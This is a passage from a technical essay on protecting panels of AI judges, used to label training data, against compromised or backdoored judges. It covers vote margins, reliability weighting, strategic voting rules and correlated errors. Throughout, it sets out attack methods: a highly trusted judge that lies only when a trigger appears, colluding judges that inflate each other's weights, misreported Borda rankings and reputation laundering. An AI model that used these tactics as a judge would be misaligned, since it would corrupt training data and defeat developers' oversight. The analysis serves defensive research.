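| Answer of at most six words | 0.020 | 0.435 | 0.689 |

Short answers cut the typical honest distance to about a twentieth of its previous value and left the attacks' distances unchanged. Fixed fields, which are closer to an ordinary rubric, helped only slightly. The attacks in this follow-up were cruder than those in the main test, so the results may overstate how well distance separates attacks from honest answers.

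A narrow rubric can also give all the honest judges the same bias, such as a preference for answers with many citations. The developer therefore has to check the new rubric against human judgments as well as measure the spread.

### Looking for a persistent lean

A compromised judge may look ordinary on one item but odd over many. Suppose an honest judge's score typically differs from the other judges' median by 1.4 points, in either direction. One score that is two points too high would be unremarkable, but over 100 items the average difference has a standard error of only 0.14, so a consistent two-point bias would be obvious.

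This is the same idea as momentum, and panels have one advantage here because the developer knows which model gave each score. There are three difficulties:

- **Honest judges lean too.** Some are simply stricter than others. A more useful test compares a judge with itself, for instance its lean on one company's answers with its lean on everyone else's. With 50 answers in each group, the standard error is 0.28, so a two-point difference would still stand out.
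- **The lean may be rare.** If a judge adds two points on only 1% of items, its average rises by 0.02, and the developer would need about 20,000 items for that to reach two standard errors. Grouping the items doesn't help if the trigger is unknown.
- **The attackers can take turns.** Karimireddy and colleagues' defense assumes that the same workers are compromised throughout. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) shows momentum failing with both the mean and the median when the attacker moves among three workers. Judges with different triggers could spread the lean among themselves in the same way.

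The test also needs a sensible threshold. In *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) adjusted each scoring model's weight according to its distance from the panel's result. On their scale from 0 to 10, a model gained weight whenever its score was less than five points from that result, so one that always scored two points too high would have gained influence. Many weights could rise to the cap, which left the rule close to a plain mean. Tian and colleagues suggest including some tasks with more reliable scores, which would also prevent compromised judges from shifting the standard used to assess them.

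### Requiring a wider margin

The developer can also decline to record a preference when the compromised judges could have decided it. The rank-shift result gives the necessary margin. If at most $f$ of $n$ judges are compromised, the median of the honest scores must lie between the panel scores with ranks

$$\frac{n+1}{2} - \frac{f}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{n+1}{2} + \frac{f}{2}$$

For seven judges and $f = 2$, these are the third and fifth scores. In the earlier comparison, the range is 7 to 9 for answer A and 6 to 8 for answer B. The ranges overlap, so the developer records nothing and avoids the wrong label.

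Discarding a pair whenever one compromised judge could have changed which median is higher can lose good data even when every judge is honest. Suppose seven honest judges give A the scores 3 to 9, one each, and each judge scores B one point higher. Changing one score could move A's median anywhere from 5 to 7 and B's anywhere from 6 to 8. Because these ranges overlap, the developer discards the pair, even though all seven judges prefer B. Attackers can also create overlaps on purpose to keep correct preferences on a chosen topic out of the dataset.

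In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, protecting a vote against compromised agents meant that it reached fewer decisions. With ten agents, two of them compromised, the original system reached a decision on 90% of tasks, or 92% when the attackers could read the honest answers first. Requiring a lead of three votes, enough to stop the two attackers from changing the winner, lowered these figures to 72% and 64%.

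A smaller margin can still close specific loopholes. In one case the honest agents split five to three, and both attackers joined the smaller side to force a tie, which the published tie-break rule resolved in their favor. Requiring a lead of at least one vote stopped this and had almost no downside.

For scores, the margin leaves far fewer pairs undecided if the developer applies it to the difference between each judge's scores for the two answers. The seven differences in the earlier comparison are −3, −3, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The third and fifth are both 1, so the developer can safely record B as the answer the honest judges prefer, even with the attack under way. The developer should leave out a pair or send it for review if the range from the third to the fifth difference includes zero.

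## Weighting judges by their record

Judges on a panel are rarely equally accurate, so a developer can often improve the labels by giving the more accurate judges more weight. This works well when every judge is honest, but it also means an attacker gains most by controlling the judge with the best record. That judge can keep its record if it gives false verdicts only when a trigger is present.

### The best weights for honest judges

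Suppose each judge votes to accept or reject an answer, the judges' errors are independent, and good and bad answers are equally common. If judge $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, its vote multiplies the odds in favor of a label by $p_i/(1-p_i)$. That is 19 for a judge that is right 95% of the time and 2.33 for one that is right 70% of the time. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the more probable label is the one whose supporters have the larger total of

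$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that no other rule for combining independent votes gives more correct labels. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, applies the result to AI judges and points out that even a bad judge can be useful. A judge that is right only 30% of the time gets a negative weight, so the rule reverses its vote, which then counts as much as the vote of a judge that is right 70% of the time.

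In a panel with one judge at 95% accuracy and four at 70%, the weights, using natural logarithms, are 2.94 for the first judge and 0.85 for each of the others. The first judge's verdict therefore stands unless all four others disagree with it. This weighted panel is right 95.4% of the time. A majority vote of the same five judges is right 90.3% of the time, which is worse than using the first judge alone.

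The developer has to estimate each judge's accuracy from test items. A judge that got all 20 items right would have infinite weight under the plain formula. Li avoids this by adding one to both the number of right verdicts and the number of wrong ones. A judge with 19 right out of 20 then gets a weight of 2.30, and one with 95 right out of 100 gets 2.77.

A more flexible rule would use a table listing the correct label for every combination of verdicts, but seven judges can produce 128 combinations of yes and no, and most would turn up too rarely to learn from. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared such tables with simpler rules, including reliability weights, on four benchmarks. The simpler rules had the lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, 11 of them by a statistically clear margin. The table had the lower error on artificial data in which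 the label depended on a particular combination of six judges' verdicts, once there were enough human labels to fill it in.

### Estimating reliability without true labels

Developers often have no correct labels to score the judges against. The usual answer is a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which estimates the labels and the judges' error rates together. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, set it out for two labels:

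1. Start with provisional labels, such as those of the majority.
2. Work out how often each judge accepts the items labeled "accept" and how often it rejects the items labeled "reject".
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each item deserves "accept". Judges that look reliable count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle, then accept every item with a probability above one half.

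If a judge is equally reliable on both labels, its weight in step 3 is the log-odds weight. The method also assumes that errors are independent. The votes alone don't determine which way round the labels go, because they fit just as well if every label is reversed and every good judge counts as a bad one. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to AI judges, chooses the direction that agrees with the majority vote.

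Li compared these rules on two sets of answer pairs with known winners, using half the pairs to measure the judges and the other half to test the rules. JudgeBench had 350 pairs and 38 judges, and RewardBench had 2,985 pairs and 104 judges, most of them reward models.

| Rule | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 70.4% | 90.2% |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.9% | 92.7% |
| Log-odds weights | 73.9% | 93.6% |
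| Log-odds weights, best three judges only | 80.3% | 95.7% |

Weighting helped on both, but by less than the theory for independent judges would suggest, since real judges often make the same mistakes. Dropping all but the best three judges helped more. That choice is dangerous under attack, because two compromised judges can then decide any label. (Li recommends keeping the whole panel, for a different reason: after a further correction, it gave better probabilities than the best three did.)

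Unlike a plain majority vote, Dawid-Skene lets judges raise each other's estimated reliability by agreeing. Suppose three honest judges are each right 70% of the time, and two compromised judges always cast the same random vote. The compromised pair sides with the majority on 81.5% of items, because it needs only one more vote for a majority. Each honest judge does so on only 68.5%. Step 3 therefore gives the compromised judges a weight of 1.48 each and the honest ones 0.78. The pair's total of 2.97 beats the honest total of 2.33, so the pair decides every label. Further rounds widen the gap until the method rates the pair as perfect and the honest judges as no better than chance. The final labels are right half the time, compared with 65.8% for a majority vote.

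A developer could catch this pair by noticing that the two never disagree. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) presents a more general test for adversaries, including cooperating ones, based on the pattern of agreement between pairs of labelers. Compromised judges that behave normally on 99% of items would leave much less evidence in that pattern.

### A trusted judge that lies on a trigger

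The earlier panel had one judge at 95% and four at 70%. If the first judge is compromised, it votes for the wrong label when a trigger is present. Under log-odds weights, the panel then reaches the wrong verdict if at least one of the four honest judges makes a mistake, which has a probability of $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%. Under equal weights, at least two of them must make a mistake, which happens 35% of the time.

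| Rule | Correct labels when all are honest | Wrong labels on attacked items |
|---|---|---|
| First judge alone | 95.0% | 100% |
| Log-odds weights | 95.4% | 76.0% |
| Equal weights | 90.3% | 34.8% |

A rare trigger hardly affects the judge's record. If the trigger appears on 1% of items, the judge's accuracy falls from 95% to about 94%, and its weight from 2.94 to 2.76. The judge could still win the vote with the support of one other judge until its measured accuracy dropped below 84.5%, which would require the trigger to appear on 11% of items.

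While the trigger stays below that 11%, the log-odds weights are also more accurate on average than equal weights, even during the attack. A developer who chose between the two rules by average accuracy would therefore pick the log-odds weights, which let the attacker succeed more than twice as often.

### Earlier attacks on reliability weights

Crowdsourcing platforms, which pay many online workers to label data, had this problem long before AI judges. A worker who always gives the wrong answer soon loses influence under Dawid-Skene. Miao and colleagues therefore designed malicious workers that agree with the honest ones on items whose label they can't change, and lie on items where the honest workers are divided. The attack program chooses their answers to maximize the number of changed labels plus a bonus for looking reliable. The attack assumes the attacker knows the honest workers' answers.

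In one dataset, 64 workers had judged whether people in photographs were smiling with genuine enjoyment. When 27% of the workers were malicious, the attack changed nearly half of the labels, while malicious workers who always disagreed or answered at random changed very few. Two malicious workers giving 250 answers each were enough to change more than 10% of the labels. On a set of 1,000 tweets with 20 honest answers each, the attack changed no more than about 2% of the labels, even with 27% malicious workers.

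Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, extended the idea to numerical scores. They attacked truth discovery, a family of methods that estimate the true values and the workers' reliability in a loop, much as Dawid-Skene does for labels. In one such method, each item's value is the weighted average of its scores. The weight of worker $u$ is then

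$$w_u = \log\frac{\sum_k D_k}{D_u}$$

where $D_u$ is the total squared distance between that worker's scores and the current values. A worker responsible for a tenth of all the distance gets a weight of 2.30, and one responsible for a third gets 1.10. The program then recalculates the values with the new weights, and so on.

Fang and colleagues wrote the attack as a two-level optimization. At the outer level, the attacker picks scores that move the chosen items as far as possible. At the inner level, the platform's loop sets new weights and values from those scores. The attack program runs the loop, adjusts the malicious scores slightly in the most damaging direction, and repeats. It keeps every score within the range of the honest ones and stops targeting items it can't move much, which keeps the malicious workers' weights high. When 20% of workers were malicious, they ended up with higher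 weights than the honest workers.

The best-known result concerns 700 short texts that workers had scored for emotion from −100 to 100. With 10% malicious workers, the error, measured as an average squared distance, rose to 93.69, so the typical shift was about 9.7 points. This is a large effect, because each attacked text had about ten honest scores and only one malicious one. With equal weights, the malicious score would have had to lie about 106 points from the honest average to shift the average that far.

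They also proposed two defenses:

- **Median of weighted averages:** the platform sorts the scores for an item, splits them into groups, takes the weighted average of each group, and uses the median of those averages. Because the groups are already in order, an odd number of groups leaves just the weighted average of the middle one. The rule is therefore close to a trimmed mean, and weights matter only among scores near the center.
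- **Removing influential workers:** the platform measures how much the results would change without each worker and drops those with the most influence. This worked better, but the platform has to know how many workers are malicious.

Neither defense was complete. On a set of temperature forecasts where 30% of the workers were malicious, the first defense still left a squared error of 14.57, which corresponds to an error of about 3.8 degrees. On a panel of AI judges, the second could also remove an honest judge that has a large influence because it is right when the others are wrong.

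### Weighting AI agents by reputation

Recent systems for AI agents repeat much of this history. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, tested groups of five agents in which three gave subtly wrong answers. Each agent starts with the same credibility score, which rises or falls after every question based on the quality of the group's answer and the agent's contribution to it. On school math problems, the scores raised the accuracy of one group of small Llama models by 20 percentage points, to 43%.

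The honest agents were outnumbered, but this doesn't contradict the limit for rules that use only the votes, because the system also relied on a separate model, GPT-4o mini, to grade the answers. The adversarial agents also misbehaved from the start, so they never had a good reputation to exploit.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, tested agents that earn a reputation first and attack later. In their example, ten agents look for the center of a circle. Seven honest agents give the right answer, and three malicious ones with excellent records all give the same wrong one. With log-odds weights, three agents with a record of 95% would have a total weight of 8.83 and seven with a record of 70% would have 5.93, so the wrong answer would win.

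MiniRep reduces an agent's weight on the current question if few other agents support its answer or a small checking model flags the answer as probably wrong. It also limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same underlying model. On competition math problems, its accuracy was 66.75% without an attack and averaged 61.95% under attack, compared with 54.37% for the best alternative. It beat every alternative in 84 of 112 attack settings. Part of the protection comes from moving back toward a majority vote, since agents lose influence when they disagree with the rest. An honest expert that is right when most others are wrong would also lose influence.

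An agent that rarely lies can keep a high reputation even when lies are punished more heavily than honesty is rewarded. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), a study of agents that report each other's misconduct, describes "reputation laundering", in which an agent mixes valid reports with false ones. In the study, with a harsher penalty for false reports, the reputation of an agent that lies half the time settles at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the same arithmetic, the reputation of an agent that lies 1% of the time would settle at 0.97.

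*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, the biases that several judges share, such as a preference for long answers. Its method tries to separate these biases from the quality of an answer without using true labels. It reduced error by up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks. By default, one version assumes that the strongest pattern of variation among the judges reflects quality. That is reasonable for honest judges, but a group of compromised judges could create a strong pattern of its own. The method can instead use a small set of human ratings to decide which pattern reflects quality.

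### Capping the weights

A developer who wants to keep the weights can cap them so that the $f$ largest add up to less than half of the total. This is the weighted version of the $2f+1$ bound. For the ten agents looking for the center of the circle, the three with the best records could each have a weight of at most 1.97, which is the weight for an agent that is right about 88% of the time.

Like the $2f+1$ bound, the cap is sufficient only if honest judges never err. On the five-judge panel, the first judge has 46% of the total weight, so the panel already meets the condition for one compromised judge, yet the attack still works 76% of the time. To ensure that the attack needs two honest mistakes to succeed, the developer has to cap the first judge's weight at less than twice that of any other judge. Every possible set of votes then gives the same result as an unweighted majority vote. This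 lower cap cuts wrong labels on attacked items from 76% to 35% but raises ordinary errors from 4.6% to 9.7%.

Adding more judges can make up for the loss. If the best judge is joined by twelve judges who are each right 70% of the time, instead of four, and all thirteen have equal weight, the panel is right 95.7% of the time when everyone is honest. If the best judge lies, the panel mislabels only 12% of attacked items. This requires running eight more judges on every item, and even more if their errors are not independent.

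Setting negative weights to zero also seems sensible. Otherwise an attacker could make a judge answer wrongly on ordinary items until the rule starts reversing its votes, then have it vote correctly when the trigger is present, so that the rule turns a correct vote into a wrong one.

### Setting the weights on trusted items

If the developer measures each judge's accuracy on items that people have carefully labeled, compromised judges can't raise each other's weights by agreeing. The two judges that cast identical random votes would score about 50% and get a weight near zero. The three honest judges would then decide the labels and be right 78.4% of the time, compared with 50% under Dawid-Skene.

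Trusted ratings can help even when most of the raters are dishonest. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, consider a manager who wants to pick out the best items in a large collection. Some raters are reliable, and the rest may collude and rate however they like. If the reliable raters are a minority, the task is impossible without the manager's own ratings, because the others could imitate a reliable group exactly, but with the items shuffled. The manager can solve this by finding large groups of raters who agree with each other, then rating a few items to see which group to believe.

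The number of ratings the manager needs doesn't grow with the size of the collection. To select a share $\beta$ of the items with an average quality within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, it is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon^2}$$

apart from constants and logarithms. For the better half of the items and a loss of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, that is about 200 ratings. But a loss of 0.1 on average could hide complete failure on a tenth of the selected items. Limiting the loss to 0.01, the scale of a trigger on 1% of items, would take about 20,000. The result also requires reliable raters to make independent errors and to rank items in roughly the same order as the manager.

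A short test on trusted items can be misleading. In 2023, Chen, Yang and colleagues, in *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing*, designed malicious workers that choose which items to label and don't need to know the platform's rule. On a test of ten trusted items, these workers did better than the honest ones in two of four datasets:

| Dataset | Malicious workers | Honest workers |
|---|---|---|
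| Order of events | 75.4% | 84.0% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 74.1% | 83.5% |
| Sentiment | 86.9% | 79.5% |
| Matching products | 90.5% | 78.6% |

With 100 trusted items, the weight of a judge at 95% accuracy is uncertain by about 0.46 either way. A longer test gives more precise weights, but it can't reveal a trigger that none of its items contain. Lengthening the test mostly takes human time, since running seven judges on a few hundred more items is cheap.

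### Separate weights for each type of content

A judge may be excellent at math and poor at medical questions, so one overall weight can be wrong for both. Separate weights for each topic also help when an attacker targets a whole topic, since 50 trusted items on that topic would expose a judge that always gives false verdicts on it.

Separate weights for each type of content multiply the number of trusted labels needed. Twenty types with 50 items each require 1,000 human labels, and the weights for each type are still rough. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) trains models to predict how reliable each judge will be on each individual text, then selects the judges with the highest predictions and weights them by those predictions. Such a model can learn which features of a text tend to mislead a judge, but only if those features occur in its training data. A compromised judge that performs very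 well on medical questions, except those with a secret trigger, would get a high weight on the questions the attacker cares about. A cap therefore needs to apply within each type of content as well as to the overall weights.

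## Voting among three or more answers

Some panels rank several answers to the same prompt instead of labeling them one at a time. In *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), each judge receives all the answers in shuffled order, without their authors' names, and ranks them from best to worst with no ties. The developer then needs a rule for choosing a winner from the rankings. With three or more answers, a compromised judge can sometimes do more damage by submitting a ranking that differs from the one the attacker prefers.

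### Five rules and one misreported ranking

These are the most common rules for $m$ answers:

- **Plurality:** the answer with the most first places wins.
- **Borda:** each judge gives $m-1$ points to its first choice, $m-2$ to its second, and so on down to 0. The highest total wins.
- **Approval:** each judge approves as many answers as it likes, and the answer with the most approvals wins.
- **Instant-runoff:** the answer with the fewest first places drops out, and its votes pass to those judges' next choices. This repeats until one answer is left.
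- **Copeland:** every pair of answers meets in a majority vote. An answer gets one point for each win and half a point for each tie, and the highest total wins.

Researchers have already applied some of these rules to language models. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, uses the Borda count to combine ranked answers from several responses.

Suppose five judges rank four answers. Three honest judges submit A, B, C, D, and a fourth honest judge submits B, A, C, D. The fifth judge is compromised, and the attacker wants B to win. The fifth judge's sincere ranking is B, A, C, D, but it can also submit B, C, D, A, which puts A last because A is B's only serious rival. For approval voting, assume each judge approves the top two answers in the ranking it submits.

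| Rule | Fifth judge submits B, A, C, D | Fifth judge submits B, C, D, A |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A wins, 3 to 2 | A wins, 3 to 2 |
| Borda | A wins, 13 to 12 | B wins, 12 to 11 |
| Approval | A and B tie at 5 | B wins, 5 to 4 |
| Instant-runoff | A wins | A wins |
| Copeland | A wins, 3 to 2 | A wins, 3 to 2 |

B wins under the Borda count, although three of the five judges put A first. The four honest judges give A a two-point lead over B. The fifth judge's sincere ranking would reduce that lead to one point, but its misreported ranking takes off three points, so B wins by one.

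Plurality, instant-runoff and Copeland all choose A whenever more than half of all the judges are honest and put A first. This is the ranked version of the earlier condition for majority votes. Borda has no such guarantee, and it gets worse as the number of answers grows. Suppose every honest judge ranks A first and B second, and $f$ of $n$ judges are compromised and rank B first and A last. B then wins if

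$$f(m-1) > n-f$$

Under a Borda count, which gives an answer one point for each answer ranked below it, two compromised judges on a panel of seven can defeat the unanimous first choice of the five honest judges with only four answers. If the honest judges all rank the same answer second, the compromised judges can rank that answer first and the honest favorite last, so that the honest judges' second choice wins by 16 points to 15. With eight answers, a single compromised judge can do the same against six honest ones, by 43 points to 42.

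Plurality has a different weakness when honest judges split their first-place votes. Suppose two compromised judges and one honest judge put B first. The other four honest judges all put B last, but two of them put A first, one puts C first and one puts D first. B wins under plurality with three votes out of seven. It can't win under instant-runoff or Copeland, because those four judges are a majority and prefer every other answer to B.

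### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

No choice among these rules removes the problem completely. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently in the 1970s. Their theorem covers every rule that meets four conditions:

- At least three answers can win, each for some set of rankings.
- Judges may submit any ranking.
- The rule always returns a single winner and doesn't use chance.
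- No judge is a dictator, whose first choice wins whatever the others submit.

For any such rule, at least one set of rankings lets some judge get a winner it prefers by misreporting. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens or how hard the misreport is to find.

Even plurality voting can be manipulated. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three voters whose first choices are *a*, *b* and *c*, where ties go to *a*. The third voter prefers *c*, then *b*, then *a*. A sincere vote for *c* would create a three-way tie and elect *a*, so the voter gets a better result by voting for *b*, which then wins with two votes.

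Dropping one of the conditions can make a rule strategy-proof, meaning that no voter can gain by misreporting. For example, a majority vote between only two answers is strategy-proof, because voting for the less preferred answer can only help that answer.

The median is another exception, which the economist Hervé Moulin analyzed in 1980. It requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each judge has an ideal score and ranks a result lower the further it moves from that score in either direction. Suppose four judges report 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the fifth judge's ideal score is 8. The median is 6 whether the fifth judge reports 8 or exaggerates and reports 10. With the mean, the same exaggeration would raise the result from 6 to 6.4. Moulin also showed that the median stays strategy-proof if the developer adds fixed scores to the judges' reports. For example, adding two 0s to a panel of seven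 gives a cautious rule that returns the third-lowest of the judges' scores.

A strategy-proof voting rule can still let compromised judges change the result. Under such a rule, a voter can't gain by misreporting its preferences, but a compromised judge's preferences are the attacker's, so even its sincere vote is an attack. In the earlier majority-vote example, two compromised judges among seven decided 25.6% of the attacked items by voting for the attacker's preferred label. Compromised judges can also shift a median within the range of honest scores, although the median is strategy-proof. Picking one judge at random and using its first choice is strategy-proof too, but if one judge in five is compromised, the attacker chooses the winner 20% of the time.

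### Evidence on strategic voting by models

In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained over 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received one voter's preferences and partial information about the other votes, then chose a ranking for that voter to submit. The researchers measured how much better the result was for the voter than under sincere voting, and compared this gain with the gain of an ideal manipulator that knew every ballot.

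Borda was easy to manipulate, even for networks that knew only which candidate won each head-to-head contest. Keeping the judges' full rankings secret would therefore not be enough to protect it. Instant-runoff was hard to manipulate with limited information, although the ideal manipulator exploited it more than some other rules. The most resistant of the eight rules overall were two that build on head-to-head contests:

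- **Minimax** picks the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is the narrowest.
- **Split Cycle** ignores the narrowest victory in each cycle of victories and picks the candidates that are then undefeated.

Networks given only the winner under sincere voting gained 30% to 40% as much as an ideal manipulator under instant-runoff, but almost nothing under Minimax or Split Cycle. These results are for a single manipulator with randomly drawn preferences. Holliday and colleagues leave coalitions to future work, so the ranking of the rules could change with two or three compromised judges.

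Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed a benchmark that tests language models on the same question. It has 600 elections with five voters and three to five candidates, under the five rules defined above. The model receives the other four ballots, the rule and the tie-breaking order. A program has tried every possible ballot, so it can check exactly whether the model's ballot improves the result. In half of the elections, the model can get a better result by misreporting its preferences.

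They publish no language-model results, only baselines for comparison. In elections where a profitable misreport exists, a random valid ballot finds one this often:

| Rule | Success of a random ballot |
|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 29.9% |
| Plurality | 26.9% |
| Copeland | 21.7% |
| Approval | 18.7% |
| Borda | 12.8% |

Borda's low figure doesn't make it safe. In the example with answers A to D, only two of the 24 possible rankings make B win outright, but both use the obvious strategy of putting the favorite first and its main rival last. The table also doesn't show how often each rule can be manipulated, because the benchmark includes equal numbers of manipulable and non-manipulable elections for every rule.

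No later study seems to have scored language models on this task. In *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026), small language models vote again after seeing a poll. However, the prompt discusses wasted votes, permits strategic voting and, under most of the voting rules, names the likely winners. A changed vote therefore wouldn't show that the model had worked out the strategy itself.

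The closest results come from matching, where a procedure uses people's ranked lists to assign them to places such as schools. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) found that agents based on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash submitted truthful lists much more often than people did in comparable experiments. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that truthfulness depends on the model.

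This evidence is only mildly reassuring, because it concerns models that nobody has tampered with, and an attacker doesn't need the judge to work out a strategy itself. If the attacker can predict the other ballots, a program can check all 120 possible rankings of five answers almost instantly. Otherwise, the attacker can train the judge to follow the recipe for Borda.

### Pairwise votes and cycles

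Many developers want pairwise preferences as training data, and a ranking of four answers contains six. A developer who adds every judge's preferences to one dataset is in effect using Borda, which scores each answer by the number of comparisons it wins. In the example, with the misreported ranking, B gets 12 wins and A gets 11. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual way to turn comparisons into scores, ranks answers by their total wins when every pair appears equally often, so it would put B first. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that some standard training methods use Borda implicitly in this way.

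Taking a majority vote on each pair before building the dataset avoids this. The dataset then records that A beat B by 3 to 2. Each majority vote is between two options, so the $2f+1$ bound applies to it.

The difficulty is that the majority preferences may form a cycle. If three honest judges submit A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Compromised judges can also create a cycle where the honest judges have a clear favorite. Take a panel of seven:

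| Judges | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Three honest | A, B, C |
| One honest | C, A, B |
| One honest | B, C, A |
| Two compromised | B, C, A |

Among the five honest judges, A beats B by 4 to 1 and C by 3 to 2. On the full panel, A beats B by 4 to 3, B beats C by 6 to 1, and C beats A by 4 to 3. The compromised judges' rankings don't look suspicious, because an honest judge submitted the same ranking. If the compromised judges had instead submitted the attacker's sincere ranking of B, A, C, A would have beaten both B and C.

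If the developer runs a knockout, the order of the contests now decides the winner. C wins if A and B meet first, A wins if B and C meet first, and B wins if A and C meet first.

A cycle also causes trouble in training. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a reward model can represent a set of preferences exactly only if they contain no cycle. When three or more labelers rank answers partly at random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows.

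Single judges also produce cycles when they compare answers two at a time. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found cycles in 4% to 8% of cases for GPT-4-Turbo and 21% to 23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), the rates were 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Asking each judge for a complete ranking prevents cycles in that judge's verdicts, but cycles can still appear when the panel's rankings are combined.

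*Voting with the Graph* (2025) describes a method that removes cycles from AI preference labels before training. The method assumes that cycles come mainly from random errors, which is reasonable for honest judges but not under attack. An attacker's preference may complete a cycle, and the method may then remove a correct preference instead.

The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that disagrees with the judges on the fewest pairs. Melnyk, Wang and Wattenhofer (2018), in *Byzantine Preferential Voting*, calculated how far compromised voters can distort it when they make up less than a third of the total. The chosen ranking can disagree with the honest voters up to

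$$\frac{n}{n-2f}$$

times as often as the best ranking would. For two compromised judges in seven, that is 2.33 times. In the example, the rankings A, B, C and B, C, A tie under the Kemeny rule, with eight disagreements each. But A, B, C has only four disagreements with the honest judges, while B, C, A has eight.

It is again safer to require a wider margin, here a lead larger than $f$. With $f=2$, the developer would record only B over C, a preference that four of the five honest judges share. The wider margin also rules out cycles among three answers. A lead of at least three means that at least five of the seven judges support each preference, so a cycle would need at least 15 supporting votes. Each judge's ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the seven judges can supply at most 14.

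### Ties as a target

In the seven-judge example, plurality, Copeland, Minimax and the Kemeny rule all produce a tie, while B wins under Borda and A wins under instant-runoff. An odd number of judges prevents ties when there are two possible answers but not when there are three or more, so the tie-breaking rule can decide the label.

An attacker who knows how the developer breaks ties can aim for a tie. In the four-answer Borda example, if ties went to B, six of the 24 rankings, instead of two, would make B win.

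Breaking two-way ties at random still lets the attacker win half of them. Leaving tied items unlabeled or sending them for review is better if the developer can do so.

Ties are common when models vote on each other's answers, because many vote for their own. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025), GPT-5 voted for its own answer 81.0% of the time when voting was anonymous, and 88.4% when the researchers revealed the models' identities. Ties rose from 14.1% to 23.2% of questions, and all 46 ties in the second setup involved at least one model voting for itself. Developers can remove this source of ties by ignoring each model's ranking of its own answer, as *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) does in one of its methods.

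### Near-duplicate answers

An attacker who can submit answers may not need to compromise a judge. Suppose that three of five honest judges prefer A to B, so A wins. The attacker then adds B′, a slightly worse copy of B that every judge ranks just below B. Three judges now rank the answers A, B, B′ and two rank them B, B′, A. Under Borda, B wins by 7 points to 6, because each of the two judges who prefer B now gives it two points more than A, while each of the other three still gives A only one point more than B.

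Plurality has the opposite problem, since a copy of the leading answer splits its support. If four of seven judges prefer A to B, but two of those four rank a copy, A′, first, B wins with three votes to two each for A and A′. Instant-runoff and Copeland handle both examples correctly. Under instant-runoff, either A or A′ drops out first, and the other then beats B by 4 to 3.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) points out that language models rarely write the same answer twice, so near-copies are more realistic than exact copies, which are easy to delete. It also shows that removing exact copies beforehand doesn't make the usual training method robust to near-copies. Near-copies can also arise without an attacker when one model writes all the answers to a prompt. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) describes the related case of slightly modified models, which voters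 would rank next to each other. The developer can limit the number of answers from each source. This stops an attacker from flooding the vote with copies, but the attacker can still submit a copy under another name.

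## How shared errors among honest judges change the bounds

The figures so far for panels with compromised judges mostly assume that honest judges make their mistakes independently, but real judges tend to be wrong on the same items. The limit of $n \ge 2f+1$ doesn't change, because it assumes that honest judges are always right. Shared errors do change how often enough honest judges are right to outvote the attacker. They also cause the panel to mislabel some items even when no judge is compromised.

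### Correlation and the effective number of votes

The error correlation $r$ of two judges measures how much more often they are wrong together than chance would produce. If each is wrong with probability $e$, then

$$r = \frac{P(\text{both wrong}) - e^2}{e(1-e)}$$

The correlation between two judges' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges are always wrong on the same items. Two judges that are each right 80% of the time are both wrong on 4% of items if their errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.4, they are both wrong on 10.4% of items, so when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 52% of the time.

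Correlation limits what averaging can achieve. If each of $n$ judges has an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $r$, the variance of their average error is $\sigma^2(1+(n-1)r)/n$. For $m$ independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes, a formula that comes from survey statistics:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

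As the panel grows, this number approaches $1/r$ and never exceeds it.

| Correlation | 3 judges | 7 judges | 21 judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7 | 21 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 7.0 | 10 |
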